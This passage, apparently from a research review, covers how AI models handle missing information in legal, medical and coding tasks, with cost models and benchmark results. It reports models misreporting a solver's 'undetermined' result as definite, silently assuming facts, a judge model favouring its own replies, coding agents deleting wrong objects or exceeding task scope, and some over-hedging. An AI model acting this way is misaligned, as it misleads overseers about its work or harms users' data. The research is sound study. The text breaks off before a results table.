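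A made-up example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose half of all gaps are easy and lower an answer's score by 10 points, and half are hard and lower it by 40. An agent states its assumption for 20% of the easy gaps and 60% of the hard ones, and stating it doesn't change the score. The runs with a stated assumption then lose 32.5 points on average and the others lose 20, entirely because the agent noticed a larger share of the hard gaps.

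One of the study's examples fits this pattern. The original question was about how temperature affects the traps of *Duddingtonia flagrans*, a fungus that catches tiny worms. The altered version replaced the species name with "a fungus". DR Tulu stated that it was interpreting the question in terms of two kinds of fungal structure, and its score fell from 0.75 to 0.25. No agent could have worked out the species from the altered question, and leaving the interpretation unstated wouldn't have helped.

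The scoring also left out the main benefit of stating an assumption, which is that the user can correct it and ask again. To test whether stating assumptions helps or hurts, an experiment would have to use the same gaps, make the agent state its assumption in a random half of the runs, and then let a user respond.

### An illustrative cost model

Whether a model should ask, state an assumption or say nothing depends on how much each option burdens the user. The following illustration uses invented numbers and measures that burden in minutes of the user's time. Suppose she asks for an analysis of last year's sales without saying whether she means the calendar year or the financial year.

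- p is the chance that the model's guess is right.
- L is the loss if a wrong guess stands.
- c is the cost of answering a clarifying question.
- r is the time it takes to read a stated assumption.
- q is the chance that she catches a wrong guess when it is stated.
- w is the rework needed once she has caught it.

The expected costs are:

Silence = (1 − p) × L

Asking = c

Stating = r + (1 − p) × [q × w + (1 − q) × L]

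The last formula has more terms because a stated assumption always takes time to read, and if it is wrong, she either catches it and pays for the rework or misses it and bears the full loss. With L = 100, c = 5, r = 1, q = 0.5 and w = 10, the costs are:

| Chance the guess is right (p) | Silence | Asking | Stating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 20 | 5 | 12 |
| 0.95 | 5 | 5 | 3.75 |
| 0.98 | 2 | 5 | 2.1 |

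Asking takes the least time on average when the model is 80% sure of its guess, stating the assumption when it is 95% sure, and silence, narrowly, when it is 98% sure. With these numbers, the best choice changes from asking to stating at about 93% and from stating to silence at about 98%. These thresholds depend heavily on the stakes. If a wrong guess wasted 1,000 minutes, asking would be best until the model was more than 99% sure.

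Stating an assumption is worth considering only if someone reads the statement carefully. At p = 0.95, where silence and asking both have a cost of 5, stating has a cost of 6 − 4.5q, which is less than 5 only if q is above about 0.22. If the user catches fewer than 22% of wrong assumptions, stating never has the lowest cost, whatever the value of p. The case for stating assumptions therefore depends heavily on how often reviewers catch wrong ones, and measurements of this come later.

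Stating an assumption saves nothing if the agent does it after an irreversible act. Suppose an agent emails the analysis to a client and then tells the user which year it assumed. If the year is wrong, she can't fix the error with ten minutes of rework because she can't unsend the email, so w is as large as L. The expected loss from stating the assumption becomes r + (1 − p) × L, which is the expected loss from silence plus the time spent reading the note. At p = 0.95 that is 6, compared with 5 for silence. If she can repair part of the damage, w lies between 10 and 100 and the note has some value. The note has its full value only if the agent writes it before acting and gives her time to object, which is close to asking.

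### Where the model comes from

Decision theorists have long treated a question as worth asking when the value of the information exceeds the burden of asking. According to *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), Paek and Horvitz applied this idea to dialogue systems in 2000. Dong, Hu and colleagues apply it to language models in *Value of Information* (2026). Their agent estimates how good its best action would be after each possible answer, averages over the answers, and subtracts how good its best action is now. It asks only if the difference exceeds the burden of asking. When a single question would settle the matter, this is the same as comparing (1 − p) × L with c. Their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions, but it chooses only between asking and acting.

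Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, add the possibility that the user corrects the model after it has acted. When simulated users could do this with little effort, the system asked fewer questions and needed fewer clarifications in total. The formula for silence above simplifies by assuming that nobody catches a wrong guess without a note. A user who asked about Venice, California, and gets a flight time from Italy will notice at once. A note is most useful for guesses that the user can't see in the result, such as the year behind a sales total.

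People partly follow a rule like this. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) gave 120 people scenarios in which a friend asks for something, such as a pot from the cabinet, in a room with one, two or three cabinets. Participants rated themselves about 20 points more likely to ask, on a 100-point scale, when there were two possible actions than when there was one, but a third made no further difference. They were also somewhat more likely to ask when a mistake would be costly, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. These ratings were of imagined situations, whereas *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) examines transcripts of people building structures together and reports that they seldom asked about ambiguous references and usually went ahead.

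### Estimating the chance of a wrong guess

A model needs a reasonable estimate of p to apply such a rule. Su and Cardie's results suggest that older models, at least, estimated it poorly, since they flagged clear questions nearly as often as ambiguous ones. An agent with the same weakness will waste the user's time with unnecessary questions. In Yang and Wang's *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026), an engineering agent that could ask questions corrected its remaining errors but also asked many questions about briefs that were already complete.

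Longer reasoning doesn't seem to make models ask more clarifying questions. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of GPT-5.4 mini above a low setting, it asked for very few clarifications, and its answers improved only slightly and inconsistently. *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) reports that nearly all models asked fewer questions than its coding tasks required, and that turning on thinking mode did not make them ask more.

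### A hidden cost of asking

The figure for c covers only the time spent answering a question, but answering questions can also change how carefully people check the result. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment in which 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions such as renting a flat or buying a smart lock. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Two of the three answers each person received broke a requirement written in the task.

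People who had answered questions accepted 52% of the faulty answers unchanged, compared with 39% for those who had not. They also spent less time reading, about 55 seconds per answer instead of 81. People accepted 43% of answers with an error in a part they had not been asked about, but 60% when the error was in a part that a question had covered. In the smart-lock task, for instance, the assistant might ask whether the person wanted to install the lock themselves, follow the reply, and then propose a two-week delivery when the task allowed one week.

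The questions made people more willing to accept whatever the assistant gave them, but no worse at telling good answers from bad ones. They accepted more correct answers too, 76% instead of 61%, so the gap between the acceptance rates for correct and faulty answers stayed about the same. If one answer in ten contains an unrelated error that wastes 100 minutes when missed, the 13-point rise in acceptance of faulty answers adds an average of 1.3 minutes to the time lost by asking. In the example above, that would raise c from 5 to 6.3, and at p = 0.95 asking would waste more time than saying nothing.

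## Legal answers when the country or key facts are missing

A tenant whose heating has broken asks a chatbot how long the landlord has to repair it, but doesn't say where they live. Suppose the law allows 7 days in one place and 30 in another. If the chatbot answers "30 days", a tenant in the first place waits more than three weeks longer than necessary. If it answers "7 days", a tenant in the second might stop paying rent on the eighth day and give the landlord grounds for eviction. Neither number is a cautious choice for everyone. "A reasonable time" might be correct in both places, but the tenant still wouldn't know when they can act.

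Checking the citation may not expose the mistake, because the rule can be real and still not apply. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, give an example from the US federal courts. The loser of a civil case usually has 30 days to appeal, but has 60 if a federal agency is a party. Someone who lost to the Department of Veterans Affairs and is told they have 30 days, with a correct citation to the 30-day rule, could give up on day 40 with 20 days left. If they hadn't said who the other party was, neither deadline would have been safe to give alone.

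### Which country a model assumes

In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (June 2026), an audit by Wang and Suresh of Brown University, they tested which country's rules models apply when a question doesn't name a country. They wrote 60 short prompts, such as "Unemployment insurance and its coverage", about rights, taxes, employment, pensions, healthcare and other public matters, and removed anything that pointed to a particular country. Seven models answered every prompt in English and in Mandarin Chinese. Four came from US developers (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B) and three from Chinese developers (DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B).

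The models answered under three conditions: with no added instructions, with an instruction to be helpful and answer "directly and concisely", and with an instruction to give only one answer. A bilingual annotator labelled each of the 2,520 answers by the country whose rules it used, without seeing which model had written it. The table gives percentages for the first and third conditions. Answers settled on one country about as often in the second condition as in the first.

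| Instruction | Developers | Question in | US | China | Other country | Several countries | General principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | US | English | 29.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 35.0 | 34.6 |
| None | US | Chinese | 0.8 | 42.9 | 0.0 | 7.5 | 48.8 |
| None | Chinese | English | 16.1 | 7.8 | 1.7 | 61.1 | 13.3 |
| None | Chinese | Chinese | 1.1 | 61.7 | 0.6 | 18.9 | 17.8 |
| One answer only | US | English | 69.6 | 0.8 | 21.2 | 0.8 | 7.5 |
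| One answer only | US | Chinese | 0.0 | 58.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 39.6 |
| One answer only | Chinese | English | 81.1 | 0.6 | 8.9 | 0.0 | 9.4 |
| One answer only | Chinese | Chinese | 5.6 | 46.1 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 47.2 |

All seven models were more likely to use Chinese rules when the question was in Chinese and US rules when it was in English. The developer's country mattered much less. GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 never applied US rules to a question in Chinese, and Qwen3-8B never applied Chinese rules to one in English. Wang and Suresh suggest that legal terms in each language mostly appear alongside one country's institutions in the training text. But they can't separate this from the effects of translation, or of hidden instructions added by the companies that run the models.

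In English, the instruction to give one answer raised the share of answers that used a single country's rules from 28% to 91%. In Chinese the share rose only from 52% to 57%, and among the Chinese-developed models it fell. Wang and Suresh report the overall rise for both languages combined, which hides this difference. A tenant who asks for a deadline wants one number, so their question is probably closer to the one-answer condition than to an open-ended prompt about unemployment insurance.

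The audit doesn't show how often the answers stated which country they assumed. An answer that began "under US law" got the same label as one that only mentioned the IRS, the US tax agency, and there was no label for asking the user where they live. But with no added instructions, at most 28% of the English answers and 52% of the Chinese answers could have relied on a single country without saying so, because the others compared countries, kept to general principles or didn't answer. These figures depend somewhat on the annotator, since a second person who relabelled 150 answers agreed on 83.3% of them.

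The audit also didn't measure errors, because the prompts had no real user behind them and so no correct country. Wang and Suresh cite a magazine article about Canadian accountants who had to correct AI advice that applied US tax rules to Canadians, but we can't tell from it how common such errors are. They recommend that a model ask for the user's location or state its assumed scope at the start of the answer, but they didn't test either remedy. The closest evidence is the comparison between conditions, which suggests that developers could at least avoid demanding a single answer.

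Even stating the country might not be enough for the tenant. US landlord-tenant law varies by state, so an answer that began "under US law" would still leave out the state, which determines the deadline.

### When a contract doesn't settle the question

A legal document can leave a question open even when the country is known. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, tested whether five models notice this. They took clauses from real non-disclosure agreements and paired each with a claim about what the agreement requires. If P is the clause and H is the claim, there are three possibilities:

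- P supports H if it is impossible for P to be true and H false.
- P contradicts H if P and H cannot both be true.
- Otherwise, H is undetermined.

One clause allows the recipient to use confidential information "solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed". The claim is that the recipient may not use it for any purpose other than those stated in the agreement. The claim resembles the clause, but follows from it only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure. The clause doesn't establish that, so the claim is undetermined. A model that calls the claim supported has silently assumed that the agreement states the purpose.

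In one version of the test, the models judged the claims directly, using the same written guidelines as the human annotators. In another, they translated the clause and the claim into formal logic. Z3, a solver that checks whether logical statements can all be true at once, then determined the answer. The table gives the two main kinds of error as percentages of all examples.

| Model | Direct: undetermined judged supported | Direct: supported judged undetermined | Z3: undetermined judged supported | Z3: supported judged undetermined |
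|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.3 | 2.5 | 3.9 | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12.1 | 9.8 | 1.1 | 21.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 17.4 | 6.5 | 8.2 | 18.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 25.9 | 1.3 | 12.6 | 14.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.4 | 4.2 | 11.3 | 27.3 |

When judging directly, all five models treated undetermined claims as supported more often than they made the opposite mistake. With Z3, the opposite mistake was more common, because the solver uses only what the translation contains and can't supply a missing assumption that connects the clause to the claim.

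The solver was cautious, but it raised accuracy only for Claude, from 63.1% to 74.5%. Accuracy fell for the other four models, partly because some of their translations wouldn't run. The solver errors the paper lists for Claude and Llama don't match their reported accuracy, so the small difference between Claude's two kinds of solver error may not be real.

The translation prompt told models to write out their assumptions, but this didn't solve the problem. For a clause that only required a party to return materials on request, one translation added permissions and obligations that would continue after the contract ended. In a third version of the test, the researchers told the models to run the solver themselves and report the result. All five sometimes reported a definite conclusion when Z3 had returned "undetermined". The rate was 15.3% for GPT-OSS and 52.5% for Qwen (28.6% without the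 invalid cases). An overseer therefore can't take a formal-looking derivation as proof that the model added nothing of its own.

### Disagreement over which assumptions are allowed

People also disagree about what a clause supports. The two annotators in *Know Your Limits* chose the same label for 81.0% of examples, compared with about 49% expected by chance, which gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.627. Most of their disagreements, like most of the models' mistakes, were about whether a claim was supported or undetermined. A logician settled the annotators' disagreements.

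The strict definition also differs from ordinary legal reading. The examples came from ContractNLI, a dataset whose labels reflected how people would normally interpret the contracts. Relabelling them under the strict definition moved 71 examples from supported to undetermined and only 14 the other way. For example, one clause covers all information "regardless of the way or form in which it is disclosed or recorded". Under the strict labels, it is undetermined whether this includes information passed on in conversation, but many lawyers would probably say it does.

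A model that calls this claim supported has violated the guidelines' instruction not to rely on legal knowledge or business practice, but it may have understood the contract correctly. The study is therefore better evidence that models add assumptions than that those assumptions are wrong.

Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues propose leaving that decision to a lawyer. A solver would find the smallest set of extra assumptions needed to settle an undetermined claim, and the lawyer would accept or reject them. In the example about permitted purposes, the lawyer would only have to check whether the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure. The researchers haven't tested this.

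### Facts that people leave out

A lawyer would normally ask for missing facts, but many people don't have a lawyer. According to Lou and Shin, about three-quarters of the 20 million cases filed in US state courts each year involve at least one party without one. They also note that legal benchmarks usually give models facts that an expert has already selected and organised.

People can leave out important details when they ask a legal question. In a small experiment reported in *LexPilot*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 16 students two minutes to read about a Chinese civil case. The students then wrote from memory to a legal assistant, asking whether the plaintiff's claims would succeed. The eight law students included 86.6% of the details that experts considered important to the dispute. The other eight included 68.1%, although their messages were only about 10% shorter.

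Three models then answered consultations that lacked key details. They told the user that details were missing only 4.2% to 7.3% of the time, and predicted the verdict outright 34.4% to 41.3% of the time.

The main benchmark used 432 cases, each in a complete version and a version without facts that the court had relied on. Ten models, most of them newer, were prompted to ask for more facts when they needed them. The best, Claude Opus 5, scored 0.72 out of 1 at telling the two versions apart. Even when models could question a simulated user, their verdict predictions were 23.84% worse on average than with the complete version. Models must also analyse the facts correctly once they have them. In *DLawBench* (2026), another test of legal consultations, GLM-5.1 scored 0.766 for including the relevant facts in its memo and 0.504 for analysing them.

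### Thomson Reuters' test and the F2 score

Thomson Reuters, which sells legal research tools, has a test called Query Sufficiency for whether models notice missing facts. *Thomson*, the company's technical report on its language models (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), describes the test as 144 legal questions that each lack one to six important facts. One question, about a goat that injured two farmhands, omits which state's law applies and who owns the goat.

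Another model judges which gaps the answer identified. The answer gets credit if it names a missing fact, asks about it, or makes its conclusion depend on it ("if your employer owns the goat..."). The judge also counts false flags, which are facts that the answer wrongly treats as missing. The final score is F2, a version of the F1 score that gives more weight to recall (R) than to precision (P):

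F2 = 5PR / (4P + R)

Suppose a question has four gaps. One model finds three of them but raises three false flags, and another finds two and raises none.

| Result | Precision | Recall | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of four gaps, three false flags | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Two of four gaps, no false flags | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

F1 prefers the second model and F2 prefers the first. The same formula in terms of counts shows how strong the preference is:

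F2 = 5 × found / (5 × found + 4 × missed + false flags)

F2 counts one missed gap as heavily as four false flags. This is reasonable if false flags are as easy to dismiss here as Wu expects them to be in code review. But a padded answer can outscore a more selective one. On the goat question, a standard list of eight questions that happened to ask about both missing facts would score 0.63, while an answer that asked only which state's law applied would score 0.56.

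Every question in the test is incomplete, so the test can't show whether a model would also ask for more facts when it already had enough. The report's main results table also combines Query Sufficiency scores with those from a test of whether models refuse to build arguments on overruled cases. Thomson-1.0-Large scored 60.3 on the combination, and the open-weight Qwen model it was built from scored 66.7, but we can't tell from this whether Thomson got worse at noticing missing facts.

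The Thomson report cites *InsufficiencyBench* (2026), by Vincent, Calloway and colleagues, as the source of the test. Three of that paper's five authors also worked on the Thomson report, so its results aren't independent of the company. *InsufficiencyBench* also includes the 58 complete questions from which the 144 incomplete ones derive, and practising attorneys annotated the set. None of the ten frontier models it tested scored above 0.46 on F2, and the median recall was 0.44. According to the paper, the models either hedged indiscriminately or silently answered using made-up facts. None both flagged the gaps in incomplete questions and answered complete ones directly.

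## Medical answers when patient information is missing

Anyone giving medical advice has to distinguish between a symptom the patient doesn't have and one the patient hasn't mentioned. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical 41-year-old woman who tells a triage tool that she has had a headache since the day before. She doesn't mention that the pain began suddenly as she lifted a suitcase, peaked within seconds and was the worst of her life. The tool doesn't ask about any of this before it suggests a tension headache or migraine, advises against a lumbar puncture (a test of the fluid around the spine) and recommends routine follow-up.

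Asking how quickly the headache reached its worst would have changed the tool's advice. A headache that peaks within seconds is a warning sign of subarachnoid haemorrhage, a potentially fatal bleed around the brain, and the patient should have gone to hospital at once. The tool treated a symptom that nobody had mentioned as one she didn't have, so its advice depended on a gradual onset that neither she nor the tool had stated.

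Some invented numbers show the size of the error. Suppose 2% of people who consult the tool about a headache have a bleed, and the pain peaks within seconds for 80% of them and for 5% of everyone else. Bayes' rule then gives these chances of a bleed:

| What the tool knows about the onset | Chance of a bleed |
|---|---|
| The pain peaked within seconds | 24.6% |
| The pain built up slowly | 0.4% |
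| Nothing, and patients never mention it unless asked | 2.0% |
| Nothing, but half of patients with a sudden onset would have mentioned it | 1.2% |

Silence is some evidence that a symptom is absent, but much weaker evidence than a "no". If the tool should send anyone with a risk above 1% to hospital, it should send the woman in both of the last two cases, but it will keep her at home if it treats her silence as a "no".

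### What patients leave out

Real users often give a chatbot very little information. In *What's Up, Doc?*, Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025) collected about 11,000 English-language health conversations from two public sets of chatbot logs. User messages averaged 24 tokens, or roughly 18 words, and 55% of the conversations contained only one user message, so those users never supplied the details they had left out.

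Some users supplied an important fact later. One asked how to lower a lab value, then explained that a clinician had called the result genetic and not actionable. Paruchuri and colleagues don't estimate how often this happens. Many health questions, such as what a vasectomy is, need no personal history.

Sivanathan and colleagues cite a randomised study of 1,298 members of the public. Three models, including GPT-4o, identified the relevant condition in 94.9% of scenarios when given a prepared description. When participants described the problem to the models in their own words, they arrived at the right condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group without AI. Missing information explains only part of the drop, because the models often named the right condition during a conversation but the participant didn't include it in their final decision.

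### Headache histories with parts removed

Sivanathan and colleagues report that the rate at which a model recognised that it could not yet decide rose only from 5.2% to 13.8% as the patient's history fell to 20% complete. The figures come from *Medical errors in large language models revealed using 1,000 synthetic clinical transcripts* (Auger and Scott, 2026). They apply to one model, GPT-5.2, and to decisions about three medical tests.

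Auger and Scott generated 1,000 fictional patients, split equally among 33 headache and facial pain diagnoses. They gave each patient symptoms that met the official criteria for the diagnosis and filled in the remaining details at random. A simulated doctor asked scripted questions, and a small OpenAI model wrote the patient's replies in one of many styles, from terse to rambling. Each transcript contained 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the history, assigned at random. The 20% transcripts covered 8 of 40 clinical features.

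GPT-5.2 and the smaller GPT-5-mini read every transcript. For each of three procedures, a CT scan, an MRI scan and a lumbar puncture, they had to answer "Yes", "No" or "Inappropriate to decide from current information". They also had to say how soon the patient needed care. The table gives percentages. Its second row covers only patients with a condition that threatened their life or sight.

| Response | GPT-5.2, full history | GPT-5.2, 20% of history | GPT-5-mini, full history | GPT-5-mini, 20% of history |
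|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Inappropriate to decide" on a test | 5.2 | 13.8 | 3.5 | 7.2 |
| Emergency sent to routine care or self-management | 7.0 | 42.9 | 9.3 | 54.8 |

The models could decline to decide by choosing the third option, so the small rise in the first row is good evidence that they seldom treated missing information as a reason to wait. GPT-5.2 also listed about 5.3 possible diagnoses whether the history was full or sparse, although a sparse history leaves more diagnoses possible. But a few symptoms can be enough to justify a scan, and the study reports no answers from doctors reading the same transcripts, so the right rate is unknown.

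In the clearest failure, the transcript omitted only the time the patient's headache began. Whether a patient with a suspected bleed needs a lumbar puncture depends on whether 12 hours have passed since onset, but both models still answered yes or no.

The second row needs more caution. The question about urgency had no "can't decide" option, so the models had to guess. Each percentage comes from only about 42 patients. Every transcript also ended by stating that a neurological examination was normal, and this reassuring fact makes up more of the information available when the history is sparse. Seven of the 33 diagnoses were emergencies, which are much rarer among real headache patients. A model that fell back on real-world frequencies would do worse here than in a clinic, so 42.9% is not an estimate of its clinical failure rate. The rise from 7.0% is more informative because the mix of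 diagnoses was the same at every level.

### Withholding half of a message

*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, July 2026) tested newer models on 50 open-ended conversations from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that OpenAI released in 2025. Afrasyab deleted the second half of the user's last message in each conversation and gave the rest to Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, a smaller model than the other three. A judge then decided whether each reply acknowledged the gap, expressed suitable uncertainty or asked a question, or instead answered confidently as though nothing were missing.

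With GPT-5.5 as the judge, Claude gave confident answers 6% of the time, GPT-5.5 14%, Grok 16% and Gemini 28%. In one case, a woman six weeks after giving birth asked for a three-month plan for mild postpartum depression and said she had good support and no harmful thoughts. GPT-5.5 wrote a full staged plan and didn't mention that anything might be missing. Her message still read as a complete request after information was removed, so the model had little sign of the gap.

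Gemini did notice when a user's question about taking a single line of cocaine stopped mid-word. It replied that the question seemed to be cut off, said what the user was probably asking, and answered with a confident "no" and advice on reducing harm. The judge still counted this as a confident answer, even though Gemini had stated its assumption, so the percentages above include some stated assumptions as well as silent ones.

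Some of the deletions were also poor tests. Afrasyab checked 33 of the shortened prompts by hand and found that 14 were still answerable and 7 were administrative or rewriting tasks. Twenty-four ended mid-word, which makes the gap obvious. Among clinical questions with a real gap, Claude had the lowest rate and Gemini had the highest.

### How the judge changes the result

Afrasyab had all four models judge the same replies. Each row of the table is a model that answered, and each column is a judge. Each cell is the percentage of that row's replies that the judge rated too confident.

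| Model answering | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Grok 4.3 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6 | 6 | 10 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 14 | 22 | 33 | 36 |
| Grok 4.3 | 16 | 22 | 26 | 26 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28 | 28 | 44 | 28 |

GPT-5.5 ranks second when it judges itself. When each model is judged only by the other three, its rate more than doubles to 30%, and it drops to third, behind Grok at 21%.

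GPT-5.5 approved its own replies 16 percentage points more often than the other judges did. Some of that gap reflects general leniency, since it also approved the other models' replies about 5 points more often. The remaining 11 points or so may reflect favouritism, but with only 50 conversations, the effect for GPT-5.5 alone could be due to chance.

The evidence is somewhat stronger for the four models together. There are 24 ways to pair four judges with four models, and pairing each judge with itself produced the strongest association of the 24. If the pairing made no difference, that would happen about 4% of the time. A judge might also favour answers in its own style without favouring the company that made it.

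Two independent clinicians and Afrasyab, who is a physician, then judged 50 of the replies without knowing which model had written them. The stricter clinician considered 48% of them too confident, and the other clinician considered 30% too confident. Among the model judges, GPT-5.5 rated the fewest of the same replies too confident, at 16%, and Grok the most, at 34%. A developer could therefore report that 16% or 48% of these replies were unsafe, depending only on who judged them.

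Using more judges didn't solve the problem. All four models approved 31 of the 50 replies, but the stricter clinician rejected about a quarter of those. The clinicians also disagreed with each other on 26% of the replies. Afrasyab suggests this disagreement could reflect two defensible policies: asking clarifying questions before giving advice, or giving conditional safety advice while acknowledging the uncertainty.

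### How benchmarks score context seeking

HealthBench grades responses in more detail than a single yes-or-no question would. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for its 5,000 conversations. Each criterion is worth positive or negative points, and *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that a judge marks whether the response met it. Some criteria reward a model for seeking missing context.

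The points are added together, so a good explanation can make up for a question the model didn't ask. Suppose the criteria for the woman with the headache gave 8 points for asking about the onset and 12 for accurate, clear information about headaches. A reply without that question could still score 12 out of 20, or 60%.

A model can therefore score well on HealthBench and still be poor at seeking missing context. On the complete versions of Afrasyab's 50 conversations, GPT-5.5 had the highest score (98%) and Claude the lowest (91%), but Claude gave the fewest confident answers when information was missing. The comparison is rough because different models judged the two tests.

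OpenAI's newer benchmark, HealthBench Professional, covers questions from clinicians. *MDIA* (2026) reports that it contains 525 tasks chosen from 15,079 conversations. According to *InclusionMed* (2026), physicians again wrote the criteria for each case, and scores run from 0 to 100 with an adjustment for length. The adjustment matters for context seeking because a long reply can otherwise collect points by covering many possibilities. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* counts recognising when more context is needed as part of progress in health and says that both benchmarks assess context awareness. But a single overall score doesn't show how well a model does on context awareness.

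The testing software can create the problem the benchmark is meant to measure. In 115 of the 525 cases, the user sends a second message that refines the first. *MDIA* reports that a reference program for running the test gives the model only the last message, although the criteria are written for a model that has seen the whole conversation.

*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, September 2026) gives information seeking its own score from 1 to 5. Before the test, clinicians list the questions essential to the case, using only what the model could have known at that point. A model that misses an essential question can score at most 2, however many other useful questions it asks. It scores 1 if it fails to address an immediate serious risk, as the headache tool did. A top score also requires avoiding unnecessary questions.

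The rubric scores expressed uncertainty separately, so a model could get some credit for writing that it can't rule out a bleed without knowing the onset. The limit of 2 is a design choice. Nobody has yet tested whether different raters would give the same scores.

### Current models in full consultations

*TeleMedBench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), released in November, lets current models question a simulated patient over a whole consultation. In 579 public cases, the models had to gather the history, explain their advice and record a care plan. The table shows six of the models, all at their "high" reasoning setting.

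| Model | Points asked about per case | Care plans that passed (%) | Consultations with a misleading or harmful medical claim (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 7.6 | 17.0 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 13.5 | 30.2 | 0.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 17.3 | 38.5 | 3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 19.3 | 38.1 | 4 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 23.1 | 41.6 | 9 |
| MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | 26.7 | 43.1 | 54 |

These models ask many questions when their task is to conduct a consultation, unlike the models in earlier sections that had to answer a single prompt. Models that asked more also tended to produce better care plans, but even the best failed more than half the time. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall result, passing on all three of care, communication and record-keeping in 23.4% of cases.

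Models that asked more questions also tended to make more serious errors in what they told patients, although Grok 4.3 was an exception. Zhu and colleagues point out that longer replies contain more claims that could be wrong, so the questions themselves may not be the cause.

### When advice should come before a question

In an emergency, giving useful advice under a stated assumption can be better than asking a question. The user who asked about cocaine might have been about to take it, and if the reply had only asked them to finish the sentence, advice could have come too late. In the cost model described earlier, an emergency weighs against asking because the user has to wait for advice. They may also never answer, since many users send only one message. Afrasyab acknowledges that a yes-or-no criterion can penalise a prudent reply that combines conditional advice with instructions on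 when to seek help.

A model can give advice and ask a question in the same reply. It could tell the woman with the headache, "If the pain peaked within seconds, go to an emergency department now. How quickly did it start?" She can act on the advice without replying, and it doesn't rely on an assumption about the onset.

Unlike the tenant in the previous section, a patient often has a cautious answer that works everywhere, which is to go to hospital. Sivanathan and colleagues mention drawbacks of giving everyone that advice, including crowded emergency departments and unnecessary tests. With the invented numbers above, sending all 100 headache patients to hospital would catch both bleeds, but the other 98 patients would go without having one. The conditional advice would send six or seven people and catch 1.6 of the two bleeds on average, so the model would still need to ask about other warning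 signs.

The quality of a model's questions matters. Sivanathan and colleagues cite one study in which prompting a model to gather more history lowered its diagnostic accuracy by up to 11.3%. In another study, which randomised 13,917 people, agents that conducted a systematic symptom interview before suggesting a diagnosis did better than agents that let the user lead.

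## Agents that act on guesses

A user can read a chatbot's advice and decide not to follow it, but when an agent runs a command, any report comes after the command has taken effect. A deep research agent that guesses wrong gives its user a poor report, while a coding agent that guesses wrong may delete a colleague's work.

A guess is also harder to see in a command than in a sentence. An answer can stay vague ("the old branch") or conditional ("if you mean last year's version"), but a command to delete something usually needs an exact name. An agent that has only a vague description must therefore choose a name, and the log then shows a precise command with no sign that the name was a guess.

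### One task in 32 wordings

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, built UnderSpecBench, a benchmark that measures how often coding agents act on the wrong object or do more than the user wanted. Its 69 families of tasks come from DevOps, the work of releasing software and keeping it running. The researchers based each family on a documented incident, a known security flaw or the behaviour of a real tool. One of the incidents they used for tasks that destroy data was GitLab's accidental deletion of its live production database in 2017.

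Each family has one correct action and 32 wordings of the request, which makes 2,208 prompts. The wordings vary along three axes:

- Intent has four levels, from a fully stated action to one that the agent has to infer. The vaguer levels also hint that the system is live.
- Target has four levels, from a unique name to a phrase such as "the stale config" that fits several objects.
- Blast radius, meaning how far the damage from a mistake could spread, has two levels. The lower one is a contained area, and the higher one is a shared or live system where nobody can undo the mistake.

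The files, the tools and the correct action stay the same across all 32 wordings, so a consistent difference in behaviour comes from the wording, not from a harder task.

One family is about deleting stale branches. A branch is a separate line of work in a project's code, and it is stale when nobody needs it any more. Suppose a project contains the branch login-2024, which the user wants to delete, and login-2023, which holds a colleague's unfinished work. These invented wordings show what each axis changes:

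| Wording | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Delete the branch login-2024 in the test copy of the project. | Nothing |
| Delete the old login branch in the test copy of the project. | Which of two branches |
| Delete the stale one in the test copy of the project. | Which object, and even what kind |
| Sort out the branch login-2024 in the test copy of the project. | Whether to delete, merge or archive it |
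| Delete the branch login-2024 in the copy that every team uses. | Nothing, but a mistake would affect everyone |

The second wording sounds specific, and login-2023 is arguably the better match for "old". An agent that chose by name would delete the colleague's work, and its log would contain an ordinary command.

### How often agents crossed a boundary

After each run, a program compared the system with its earlier state and checked for three things: the intended action on the intended object, any change to a wrong object, and any action beyond the scope of the task. Ji and colleagues call a run a safe success only if the first occurred and the other two did not. Deleting every branch whose name starts with "login" would remove the right branch but also login-2023, and a test that checks only for completion might still pass it. Even on the right branch, a forced deletion could exceed the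 scope if an ordinary one would have worked.

The researchers tested three models in three harnesses. A harness is the software that turns a model into an agent by giving it tools and returning the results. The table gives percentages of all runs, except in the fifth column.

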